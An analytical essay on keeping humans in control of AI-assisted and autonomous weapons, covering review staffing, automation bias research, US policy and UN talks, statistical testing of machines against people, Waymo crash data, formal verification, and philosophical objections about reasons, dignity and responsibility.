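Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) quotes Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy as saying that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in this year's war against Iran. With eight-hour shifts, reviewing that many would require:

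| Time per review | Reviews per person per hour | People needed for 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 150 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 25 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 5 | 25 |
| 30 minutes | fewer than 2 | 75 |

Twenty-five reviewers is not many for a large army, and neither is the fifty it would need to have two people check each target. Staffing alone therefore doesn't explain very short reviews of planned strikes. For urgent strikes, the problem is that alerts arrive in bunches. If four arrive together at a desk with one supervisor, the last waits half an hour for review. The supervisor will be tempted to spend two minutes on each, and a machine designed to proceed unless someone objects will act without waiting for the review.

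### Making human review work better

Showing people the machine's explanation is a common remedy for overreliance, but it often just gives them another reason to agree. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs that demanded more of users. Their 199 participants chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals, with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a buyer who relied on users' satisfaction might well choose a less effective one.

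In a 2000 follow-up to their flight experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that accountability also helps. Students made fewer errors of both kinds if they expected to have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. But in another experiment from the same group, pairs were as likely as individuals to miss what the automation missed and to follow its wrong advice. This is a reason to be cautious about safeguards like the two codes in Arkin's override, because two people who look at the same screen can make the same mistake. It would be better to have the second person start from the raw images.

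Breast screening provides the best large-scale evidence for redesigning the whole process. MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a system in which software first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the second method found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading. Radiologists still judged every scan, but the software's score determined how many of them read it. A targeting desk could similarly give thirty minutes to a car in a crowded street and two minutes to a tank in a field. Unlike cancers, however, enemies disguise themselves to get a low score.

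Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS*, by Bryan Jack, a US Army legal adviser, describes work on pairing an algorithm that recognises targets with another that looks for reasons to avoid civilian harm. A reviewer who sees "rifle, 94 per cent" next to "possible hospital guard" has a reason to question the target. Reviewers could also receive occasional test cases with known answers, as airport screeners receive fake images of weapons. The army could then measure how often they catch mistakes.

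### The American rule

The main American policy on supervising autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can vary with the weapon and the situation. People can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without approving each shot, so all three arrangements can comply.

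The directive sets conditions on autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them. Michael Horowitz, a researcher on automation bias who was then the Pentagon official responsible for the directive, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, senior approval before development and again before use. The 2012 version also prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from starting to choose their own targets when communications fail.

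It applies only to weapon systems, so it would probably exclude a program that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. The Gaza allegations are a good reason to agree, because a rule about the missile would not affect a 20-second review before launch.

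On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, to keep pace with AI. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a hasty revision could shorten testing or weaken commanders' judgement. The same month, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. This would make it harder for a defence secretary to drop the phrase, but would not make the phrase more precise.

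### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, a private company, has tried to set a stricter limit. It refused to let the US military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reports. Anthropic's objection to the weapons use is mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this year that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

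The government does not want suppliers to have this kind of power over the armed forces. According to The Next Web, President Trump's memorandum ordering the new directive also bans suppliers from "pulling the plug" on the military's AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that the people who defend the country deserve "the best, most secure and most reliable AI in the world".

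Amodei's argument depends on what the models can safely do, and test results could change the answer. The government is arguing about who gets to decide, so its argument would apply even if Amodei were right about reliability. A supplier that can refuse is one of the few outside checks on a government that controls its own software, and Arkin's governor could not provide such a check. But voters can't remove a supplier, and another company may accept the contract.

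### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

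The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Løvold (2026) describes the final night of talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. (Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for new rules.) At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three the draft proposed only to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions. The conference approved this wording on 21 November. Experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be legally binding.

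ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, called for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would remove the hardest recognition problems, such as telling whether someone is surrendering or directly participating in hostilities.

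Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, who support binding rules, argue in Asia Times that proportionality is a qualitative judgement that only a person can make, however precise a machine's numbers look. They also reject the argument that autonomous weapons are inevitable because rivals will build them, since an enemy's conduct doesn't release a state from its own legal duties. They are right about the law, but the military pressure to keep up with rivals remains, and it helps explain why the states with the most advanced weapons resist new rules.

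Those states say that existing law is enough. Russia took this position at the conference, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Jack makes the argument in more detail. He accepts that autonomous weapons will be imperfect, but points out that the laws of war already apply to whoever uses them, that armies have long used partly autonomous weapons, and that states still haven't agreed on a definition of "human control" after a decade of talks. He would let commanders decide when to restrict a weapon to military objects, as they do with rules of engagement, instead of building the restriction in. The Lieber Institute article is less persuasive when it claims that armies have often used such weapons "without issue", because it gives no count of mistakes and some of its examples, such as an Israeli program that recommends targets, are not autonomous weapons.

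The missing definition may matter less than Jack thinks. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, by the lawyer Elliot Winter, summarises a list that the chair of the UN expert group issued in April 2026. Under the list, states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, be able to anticipate and control their effects, prevent them from significantly changing their own mission, confine them to a defined area, and be able to deactivate them in time. States could adopt most of these as rules without agreeing on what control is. Winter objects that the list leaves out the power to intervene in a particular attack. Scholars' proposals for that power range from the ability to cancel an attack to direct control at all times. The strictest would rule out any weapon meant to keep working after its radio link fails.

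## Testing whether a machine does better than people

How much power a supervisor should have to overrule a machine depends partly on which of them makes fewer mistakes. There is hardly any evidence about this for weapons. Trabucco and Heller say that systematic comparison of autonomous weapons and soldiers is "completely absent" from the legal debate. They propose that, for each rule of war, researchers list the tasks that following the rule requires, measure how well machines and soldiers do each task now, estimate how far each could improve, and map the situations in which one would outperform the other. The estimates of improvement are forecasts, so a decision about a weapon that exists today should depend on the measurements of current performance.

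### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose an army wants to know whether the drone at the hospital should make its own decisions. Researchers could collect recordings of 1,000 encounters, 500 with combatants and 500 with civilians, and have both soldiers and the drone's software choose what to do in each.

The soldiers and the software need the same pictures, time limit and options, including looking again. If the software gets radar data that the soldiers never see, the trial partly measures the value of that data, which the army could also give to the soldiers.

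Testers need to measure human performance as carefully as the machine's. Rested officers in a quiet room will probably make fewer mistakes than Heller's exhausted recruit, so their results would overstate how well people perform in combat. Testing the machine on clean recordings would similarly overstate its performance. The army also has to decide whether the machine must beat the average soldier or a well-trained, attentive one.

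Before the trial, the researchers should agree on what counts as an error and how bad each kind is. Otherwise, the army could pick the most flattering measure afterwards. Identification errors can be checked if a later investigation established who the people were. Proportionality is harder to judge because legal experts disagree about many cases, so a trial might have to use only cases on which they agree.

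The trial also needs three groups, or arms: people alone, the machine alone, and people with the machine's advice. With invented results, it might turn out like this:

| Arm | Civilians wrongly attacked, out of 500 | Combatants wrongly spared, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 25 | 60 |
| Machine alone | 15 | 40 |
| Person with machine | 10 | 70 |

A trial with only the first two arms would favour letting the machine decide, since it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. But a person with the machine's advice attacks the fewest civilians, so that arrangement is best for anyone who thinks attacking a civilian is more than six times as bad as sparing a combatant. Researchers can't assume this result, because people sometimes overrule a machine when it is right.

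An average can also hide worse results for one group. Suppose human lookouts and a rescue boat's software each search for 900 adults and 100 children. The lookouts miss 5 per cent of each group, or 50 people in total. The software misses 2 per cent of the adults and 20 per cent of the children, which is 18 adults and 20 children, or 38 people. It finds more people overall but misses children four times as often as the lookouts. Testers would discover this only if they analysed the groups separately and included enough children to measure the difference reliably.

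### How many decisions a test needs

If a machine's true error rate is *R*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *R*)ⁿ. To show with confidence *C* that the rate is below *R*, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 1 − *C*. For small error rates, the number is approximately

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(1 − *C*) is about 3. Testers therefore need about 300 trials without an error to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. If the machine makes one error, the 300 becomes about 474. Even a perfect score in 300 trials would not show that the machine beats people whose error rate is 0.5 per cent.

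Comparing two measured error rates usually takes many more decisions, because chance affects both. If people's error rate is *p*₁ and the machine's is *p*₂, each arm needs about

*n* = 6.18 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

decisions. The 6.18 comes from two choices about the test. It should wrongly favour a machine that is no better than people only 5 per cent of the time, and it should detect a real improvement of the stated size 80 per cent of the time.

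| People's error rate | Machine's error rate | Decisions needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 155 |
| 10% | 8% | 2,530 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 3,680 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 27,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 278,000 |

Demonstrating a small improvement on rare errors therefore takes a great deal of testing. At ten minutes per decision, 27,600 decisions would take 4,600 hours, or a little over a week's work for 100 officers. An army could manage that with recorded cases, but it could hardly arrange 27,600 real encounters with civilians. Testing the machine and the officers on the same cases can greatly reduce the number needed if both tend to err on the same ones. If the machine's only mistakes were ones the officers also made, roughly 3,000 cases would be enough.

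### Linked trials and changing software

These calculations assume that trials are independent, so that one result gives no information about the next. Thirty pictures from the same flight share the same light, weather and camera, so a machine that gets the first one right will probably get most of the others right too. A common correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of trials in each batch and *ρ* is how similar the results within a batch are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If an army tests 3,000 pictures from 100 flights and *ρ* is 0.3, it divides by 9.7, so the pictures are worth only about 309 independent ones. A perfect score would then show an error rate below about 1 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. The human arm has the same problem, because one officer who makes 276 decisions may repeat the same mistake.

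The correction can't make up for conditions that were never tested. If all 100 flights took place in summer, the test would provide no evidence about whether the drones can recognise a red cross under snow. Testing more drones in summer would not help, since they all run the same software.

An update that fixes one error can introduce another. If the engineers have studied the failures, testing the new version on the same pictures is not enough, because they may have fixed only those cases. Testers should keep some cases secret from the engineers for each new version.

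### Driving, the best-measured case

Driving is easier to study than war because police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles autonomous cars would need to cover to demonstrate their safety. American crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

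If the fleet's true death rate were 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, showing this would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars. Showing the same difference in reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, would take 161 million miles. These numbers are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, largely because of better vehicle design. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended pilot schemes, simulations and regulations that adapt as evidence comes in.

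Driverless taxis have since supplied many of the missing miles. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crash rates with those of people driving in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction |
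|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo counts crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. For the human baseline, it uses police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. Because police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes, it raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be about 74 per cent lower.

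Waymo's percentages imply about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Chance could have made the number unusually low, but even nine would be 84 per cent fewer than the human figure. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is close to 275 million miles, but that distance would be enough only for a fleet with no deaths, and the threshold is based on the national death rate for all roads.

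### What critics of the driving figures say

Waymo is assessing its own product, which is an obvious concern. However, it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations, and its method has passed peer review, including in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, has also done its own analysis. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

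The average in the IIHS results also hides large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so the higher rate could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real problem. The results also depend on which crashes are counted. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, while the IIHS figure of 35 per cent includes crashes that only damaged property.

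Another criticism is that the taxis often travel empty, so they carry fewer people who could be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved in a crash and that its airbags work whether or not the car is empty. Empty seats also can't explain why injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93 per cent lower.

The choice of baseline is harder to settle. The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted people and people in old cars, so a machine could beat it and still do worse than a careful driver in a new car. Waymo says that nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive. It cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models. Vehicle age therefore seems to explain little of the difference, but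 the effect of more careful driving is still unknown.

Waymo also pools data from many software versions. In an invented example, its cars have 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over their first 250 million miles, and a new version then has 1.5 over the next 21 million. The overall rate would be 0.67, the same as the published figure, although the new version was more than twice as dangerous. Waymo says that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part for firm conclusions, and that it evaluates each version separately before release. That is a reasonable defence of using a long-term average, but the average does not show how safe the latest version is.

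In unusual situations, the cars can also request information from a person at a remote centre. The figures are therefore for a machine with occasional human help, which is closer to the third arm of a trial than to a machine working alone.

None of these criticisms seems large enough to reverse the main result for the streets where Waymo operates. Whether that result applies to other companies is unknown, because IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. They have to report their crashes but not their mileage. IIHS warns that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

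### What avoiding crashes shows about ethics

The driving results are strong evidence that a machine can cause less harm than the average person in a task where mistakes can kill. They support Arkin's point about tiredness and other human weaknesses, since alcohol alone is a factor in 41 per cent of fatal American crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock.

But a car avoids most crashes by noticing hazards and braking in time, without choosing whom to hit. Dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine survey are probably so rare on the road that a car could make a terrible choice in every one without much effect on its crash rate. The crash rate also doesn't show whether the car's reasons were good.

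Ordinary driving involves less dramatic ethical choices, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how slowly to pass a school. Crash rates for different road users are some evidence of how machines handle these choices. Waymo's rate of injury crashes with cyclists was 86 per cent lower than human drivers', and its rate of rear-end injury crashes was 48 per cent lower. Its passengers' safety does not seem to have come at the expense of people outside the car.

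The evidence from driving transfers poorly to weapons. A driver's own interests, the law and concern for others nearly always favour avoiding a collision, but a weapon has to hit some people and spare others while an enemy tries to deceive it. Crashes are also usually obvious, whereas nobody may ever discover that a drone killed the wrong person.

### Proving what a decision component will do

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every case within a precise description of a system, whereas a test covers only a sample of cases. Dennis and colleagues applied one method of formal verification, model checking, to Winfield's consequence engine. Model-checking software searches every possible course of events in a program for one that breaks a stated rule.

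They rewrote the engine as a new program and put it in a simulated grid of 25 squares with a hole in the centre. A robot and two people started along one side. At each step, each person had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could move to any square.

They proved that the robot always reached its destination, but could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the second person fell in with a probability of about 72 per cent. They also proved that if the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to that person, it would never later believe that the person had fallen in.

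They then tested the decision component without the grid. It had to choose among four actions, each with any combination of four predicted results: a person falls into the hole, the robot falls in, a person has a collision, or the robot has one. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 in total. The checker covered them all and proved, for example, that the component never chose an action that would let a person fall in unless every other action would too. For that rule, the proof is better evidence than 300 successful trials, after which the error rate could still be nearly 1 per cent.

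The proof covers only the step from predictions to choice. If a faulty camera makes the hole look like a shadow, the engine may predict that the person is safe and let the robot carry on. The person then falls in, even though the component followed its rule and the proof is correct. A simulator that predicts a person's movements badly would have the same effect.

The component also evaluates only one action at a time, so it could not predict that the robot's first move in the grid would leave the second person out of reach. The proof assumes that people should rank above robots, and it applies to the rewritten program, not to the one that controlled Winfield's real robots.

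Similar proofs exist for ETHAN, the system that ranks plans for unmanned aircraft. Dennis and Fisher report that model checking showed ETHAN would choose a plan that broke an ethical principle only if every other available plan was worse. ETHAN also relied on another program to identify which principles each plan would break. Engineers can therefore use proofs to check the decision rules and save expensive trials for the sensors and predictions.

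### Moral Turing tests

Another approach is to ask people to judge the machine. In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a moral version of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge questions a person and a machine about morality, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. A judge might identify the machine because it was morally better than the person, so the philosophers also considered a comparative version, in which the judge says which of the two is less moral.

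Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified moral Turing test with 299 American adults in 2024. The participants rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above people's on almost every measure, but they also identified the machine's answers more often than chance, so it failed by the test's original standard. As in other studies of language models' advice, the ratings measure how good the answers seemed, not whether they were right.

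Many tests score a machine by how often it agrees with people. Such a test can't show that the machine is better than people, because any disagreement counts against it. Suppose people judge 90 of 100 cases correctly. A machine that copies all their judgements, including the 10 mistakes, scores 100, while a machine that judges every case correctly scores only 90.

Checking whether a machine agrees with people is still useful for finding machines that make bizarre choices. To show that a machine does better than people, testers need a standard that doesn't come from the people it is compared with. For triage, this could be what later happened to the patients. For an attack, it could be the verdict of a panel that had a week to study evidence an officer had to judge in a minute. Where even such a panel remains divided, testers can measure whether the machine is consistent and follows its orders,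 but not whether its moral judgement is better than people's.

### Weapons and the ASIMOV programme

No public field data on weapons seem good enough to compare machines with people. Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft and the drone strike at the Ukrainian petrol station are well-documented failures, but calculating an error rate also requires the total number of decisions. Weapon makers and armies would have to publish that number, much as Waymo publishes its mileage.

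Researchers would also need to know who or what made each decision. Trabucco and Heller note that Russia's Lancet drones and Ukraine's Punisher drones have autonomous functions, but that people normally supervise them, so it was unclear whether either side had used them fully autonomously. Commanders may also send drones and soldiers on different missions, and the error rates would then partly reflect the missions. An army could avoid some of these problems by having software record what it would have done while people made the real decisions. The army could then compare both sets of choices for the same encounters, although it would not know what would have happened if the software had been in control.

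DARPA is trying to develop a measure for such tests through its ASIMOV programme, which is separate from Google DeepMind's benchmark of the same name. The call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sets out a two-phase, 24-month plan to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous weapon performs in it. For example, a tank alone in a desert should score as easy, and six armed people beside a hospital as hard. Contractors would generate simulated scenes and vary them to see how the scores change.

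In the first phase, DARPA planned to judge each scoring system by its coverage (the share of situations and weapons it can assess) and its repeatability (how much small changes to a situation affect the score). In the second phase, the contractors would simplify the system while keeping at least 90 per cent of that coverage. Measuring difficulty could make comparisons fairer, because an army could check whether a machine that does well on average fails in the hardest cases.

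A scoring system could do well on all three criteria and still measure the wrong thing. Some of DARPA's examples of ethical qualities concern the developers' conduct, such as taking steps to minimise bias and keeping auditable records. A carefully documented weapon could score well on these and still attack the hospital's guards. The programme also deliberately concentrates on how a weapon reasons, so even an excellent score would leave its ability to detect objects untested.

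DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, and the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." No results appear to be public yet. None of the three criteria compares a machine with people, so even a successful scoring system would need another trial in which officers face the same simulated situations.

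## Objections that better performance would not answer

Some philosophers and lawyers would object to autonomous weapons even if a trial showed that they chose targets more accurately than soldiers. Nobody has yet run such a trial, but the philosopher John Danaher gives a hypothetical example in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), in which a soldier picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and an autonomous weapon does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, soldiers would make 200 wrongful attacks and machines would make 50. Several of the objections would apply even if the machines never made a mistake.

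### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published one of these objections in 2015. It goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who decides to kill a person in war should do it for the right reasons, for example because that person is an enemy fighter who threatens others.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
3. A machine can't act for reasons, because it has no attitudes towards the facts it processes.
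4. So there is something wrong with letting a machine decide whom to kill, however well it chooses.

According to Danaher, Purves and his co-authors accept that a machine might miss fewer relevant facts than a soldier and carry out its decisions more reliably. Their complaint is that it would only conform to morality. (They also argued that no machine could exercise moral judgement, because nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules. Danaher replied that a machine might learn from examples without such a list, and language models have since gone a long way towards doing so.)

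To support the first premise, they imagine a racist who joins a justified war to kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He attacks only lawful targets, but most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such men on purpose. The human they consider most like a machine is a sociopath who follows every rule but is unmoved by any moral reason.

A guided missile, like an autonomous weapon, does not act for reasons. Few people think that makes it wrong to fire one, because the reasons that matter are those of the person who fires it. Heller makes the same argument about weapons that find their own targets, such as the Mark 46 torpedo, which has been in service since the early 1960s and seeks out any submarine within range rather than a particular one. Purves and colleagues answer that an autonomous weapon is not inert like a missile, because its purpose is to choose between targets.

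The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much the machine has to work out. If a commander orders a drone to attack tanks in an empty valley, the commander's reasons cover every attack it makes. If the order is to stop anyone who threatens a convoy, the drone has to determine what counts as a threat, and it may kill someone for a reason the commander never considered.

Oddly, the objection applies to a landmine that can recognise civilians and spare them, but not to an ordinary mine, which doesn't choose its victims. Purves and colleagues accept this and say that the lives saved may outweigh the objection. Even Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, says in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that it is "hard to get too worried" about a mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle.

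The argument is harder to defend when the machine is compared with real soldiers, some of whom keep to the law but fight out of hatred, boredom or a wish for revenge. Garry Young, in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), argues that a machine that can't act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. On this view, only ideal troops would be better than the machine in terms of reasons, and even then the machine might save more lives.

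Rescue gives Young's view some support, because people seem to object when a rescuer acts on a bad reason but not when a rescuer lacks a good one. A lifeguard who saves a swimmer to impress a friend has still saved the swimmer, and hardly anyone would prefer a less reliable lifeguard with purer motives. But if a lifeguard can reach only one of two swimmers and leaves the other because of his race, he wrongs that swimmer, even though the same number of people survive. An autonomous boat that picked between them at random would wrong neither, although it would have no reasons of its own.

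Defenders of the objection could reply that killing, unlike saving someone, needs a justification. That is true, but the justification for an attack can come from the facts and from the person who ordered it. Purves and colleagues themselves don't treat their objection as decisive. In a passage Heller quotes, they allow that cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override it.

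### Dignity

The dignity objection usually holds that an attacker owes even an enemy in war respect as a human being, that this respect requires a person to recognise the enemy's humanity before deciding to kill, and that nobody does this when a machine selects the target. Peter Asaro made an early version of the argument in 2012. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, wrote that a machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a person.

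In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell compares killing by machine to the mechanised slaughter of cattle and argues that a person must be present when the decision to kill is made. O'Connell holds that even a psychologically impaired person's decision to kill would respect the victim's dignity more than any machine's could. This is hard to accept when the person is a racist soldier who kills people because he denies that they are his equals.

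Heller's main reply is that people already kill one another in the way the objection condemns. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet don't see the faces of the people below. Gunners fire where radar has located enemy artillery, without knowing who is there. In "signature strikes", drone operators have attacked groups of men whose behaviour seemed to fit a pattern of terrorist activity, without knowing their names. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins are sympathetic to such objections, but in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* they admit that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a machine or a person does the killing.

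This reply shows that the problem is not unique to autonomous weapons, but a critic could conclude that signature strikes are wrong too. Sparrow notes in *Robots and Respect* that the comparison might simply make people less comfortable with landmines and long-range killing.

Sparrow's own version of the argument starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we do to people intentionally, even in war, must be aimed at them as subjects. A machine seems unable to do this, but Sparrow concedes that a robot may be only a tool, in which case the relationship that matters is between the victims and the officer who launched it. That officer may not know whom the robot will attack, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't usually know who is there either.

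Sparrow therefore appeals instead to what people take the use of such weapons to mean. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the enemy no suffering, but it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt. If most people see sending a robot to kill in the same way, doing so expresses disrespect, whatever the officer feels. Sparrow admits that this makes the case against the weapons weaker than critics might like, because social conventions can change. Another weakness of the comparison is that leaving a corpse alone kills nobody, whereas refusing to use the more accurate machine would, on our supposition, lead to civilian deaths.

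Civilians might reasonably prefer the machines. Suppose that soldiers searching a town of 10,000 people would wrongly kill 20 residents, and machines would wrongly kill 5. Using machines would reduce each resident's risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000, and a parent could choose them for that reason without misunderstanding dignity. Sparrow discusses a claim that civilians in the tribal areas of Pakistan preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were more destructive. He replies that such consent is close to coerced, because the residents are in effect told to accept the robots or face the troops.

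That is a good reason not to treat the residents' preference as permission to attack the town. If the attack is unjustified, neither force should go in. But if it is justified and will happen anyway, it is hard to see how overruling the residents for the sake of their dignity respects them.

Enemy soldiers, however, do not benefit from this lower risk. A more accurate machine may put them in more danger, especially if it never shows mercy, as some soldiers do. Heller suggests that they might still prefer a quick death from an accurate machine to a flamethrower or a badly aimed bullet, but that argument supports accurate weapons of any kind. The dignity objection is therefore stronger for combatants than for civilians, although the debate usually focuses on civilian deaths.

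### Who answers for a wrongful death

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine does serious wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, and finds a problem with each. The argument also depends on the premise that it is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can answer for what it does.

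| Candidate | Why blame seems unfair | Strongest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The more autonomous the machine, the less its programmer controls what it does | A programmer who knew of a dangerous fault and hid it is to blame |
| Commander | The commander did not choose or foresee the attack | The commander chose to send a machine that could make such a mistake |
| Machine | Nobody can punish it | Its mistakes can still be traced to people's decisions |

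Sparrow objects to an army declaring that the commander is always responsible, because officers would then sometimes take full blame for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). The same objection applies to assigning responsibility through the typed name that Arkin's responsibility advisor collects before a mission.

Criminal law would not always hold someone responsible for harm a robot causes. Command responsibility makes superiors liable if they knew, or should have known, about a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that commanders would usually escape liability for a robot's actions, partly because a robot doesn't have the mental state a crime requires. Programmers and manufacturers would usually escape liability too, because they might not intend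 or even foresee the harm.

Heller agrees that a machine can't be a criminal subordinate, but points out that the people who program and operate it can be. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who launched it may not have known that it could do this, while a programmer who tested it knew and let it go into service. The programmer could be guilty of a war crime, and so could a superior who knew and did nothing. An international tribunal has held that prosecutors don't have to name the individual culprit if they can show that he or she belonged to a group under the superior's control.

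That leaves real accidents, which nobody intended or knowingly risked. Heller accepts that nobody would be criminally responsible for these, but says the same is true when soldiers cause them. A soldier who destroys an ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has not committed a war crime, even if that belief is grossly negligent.

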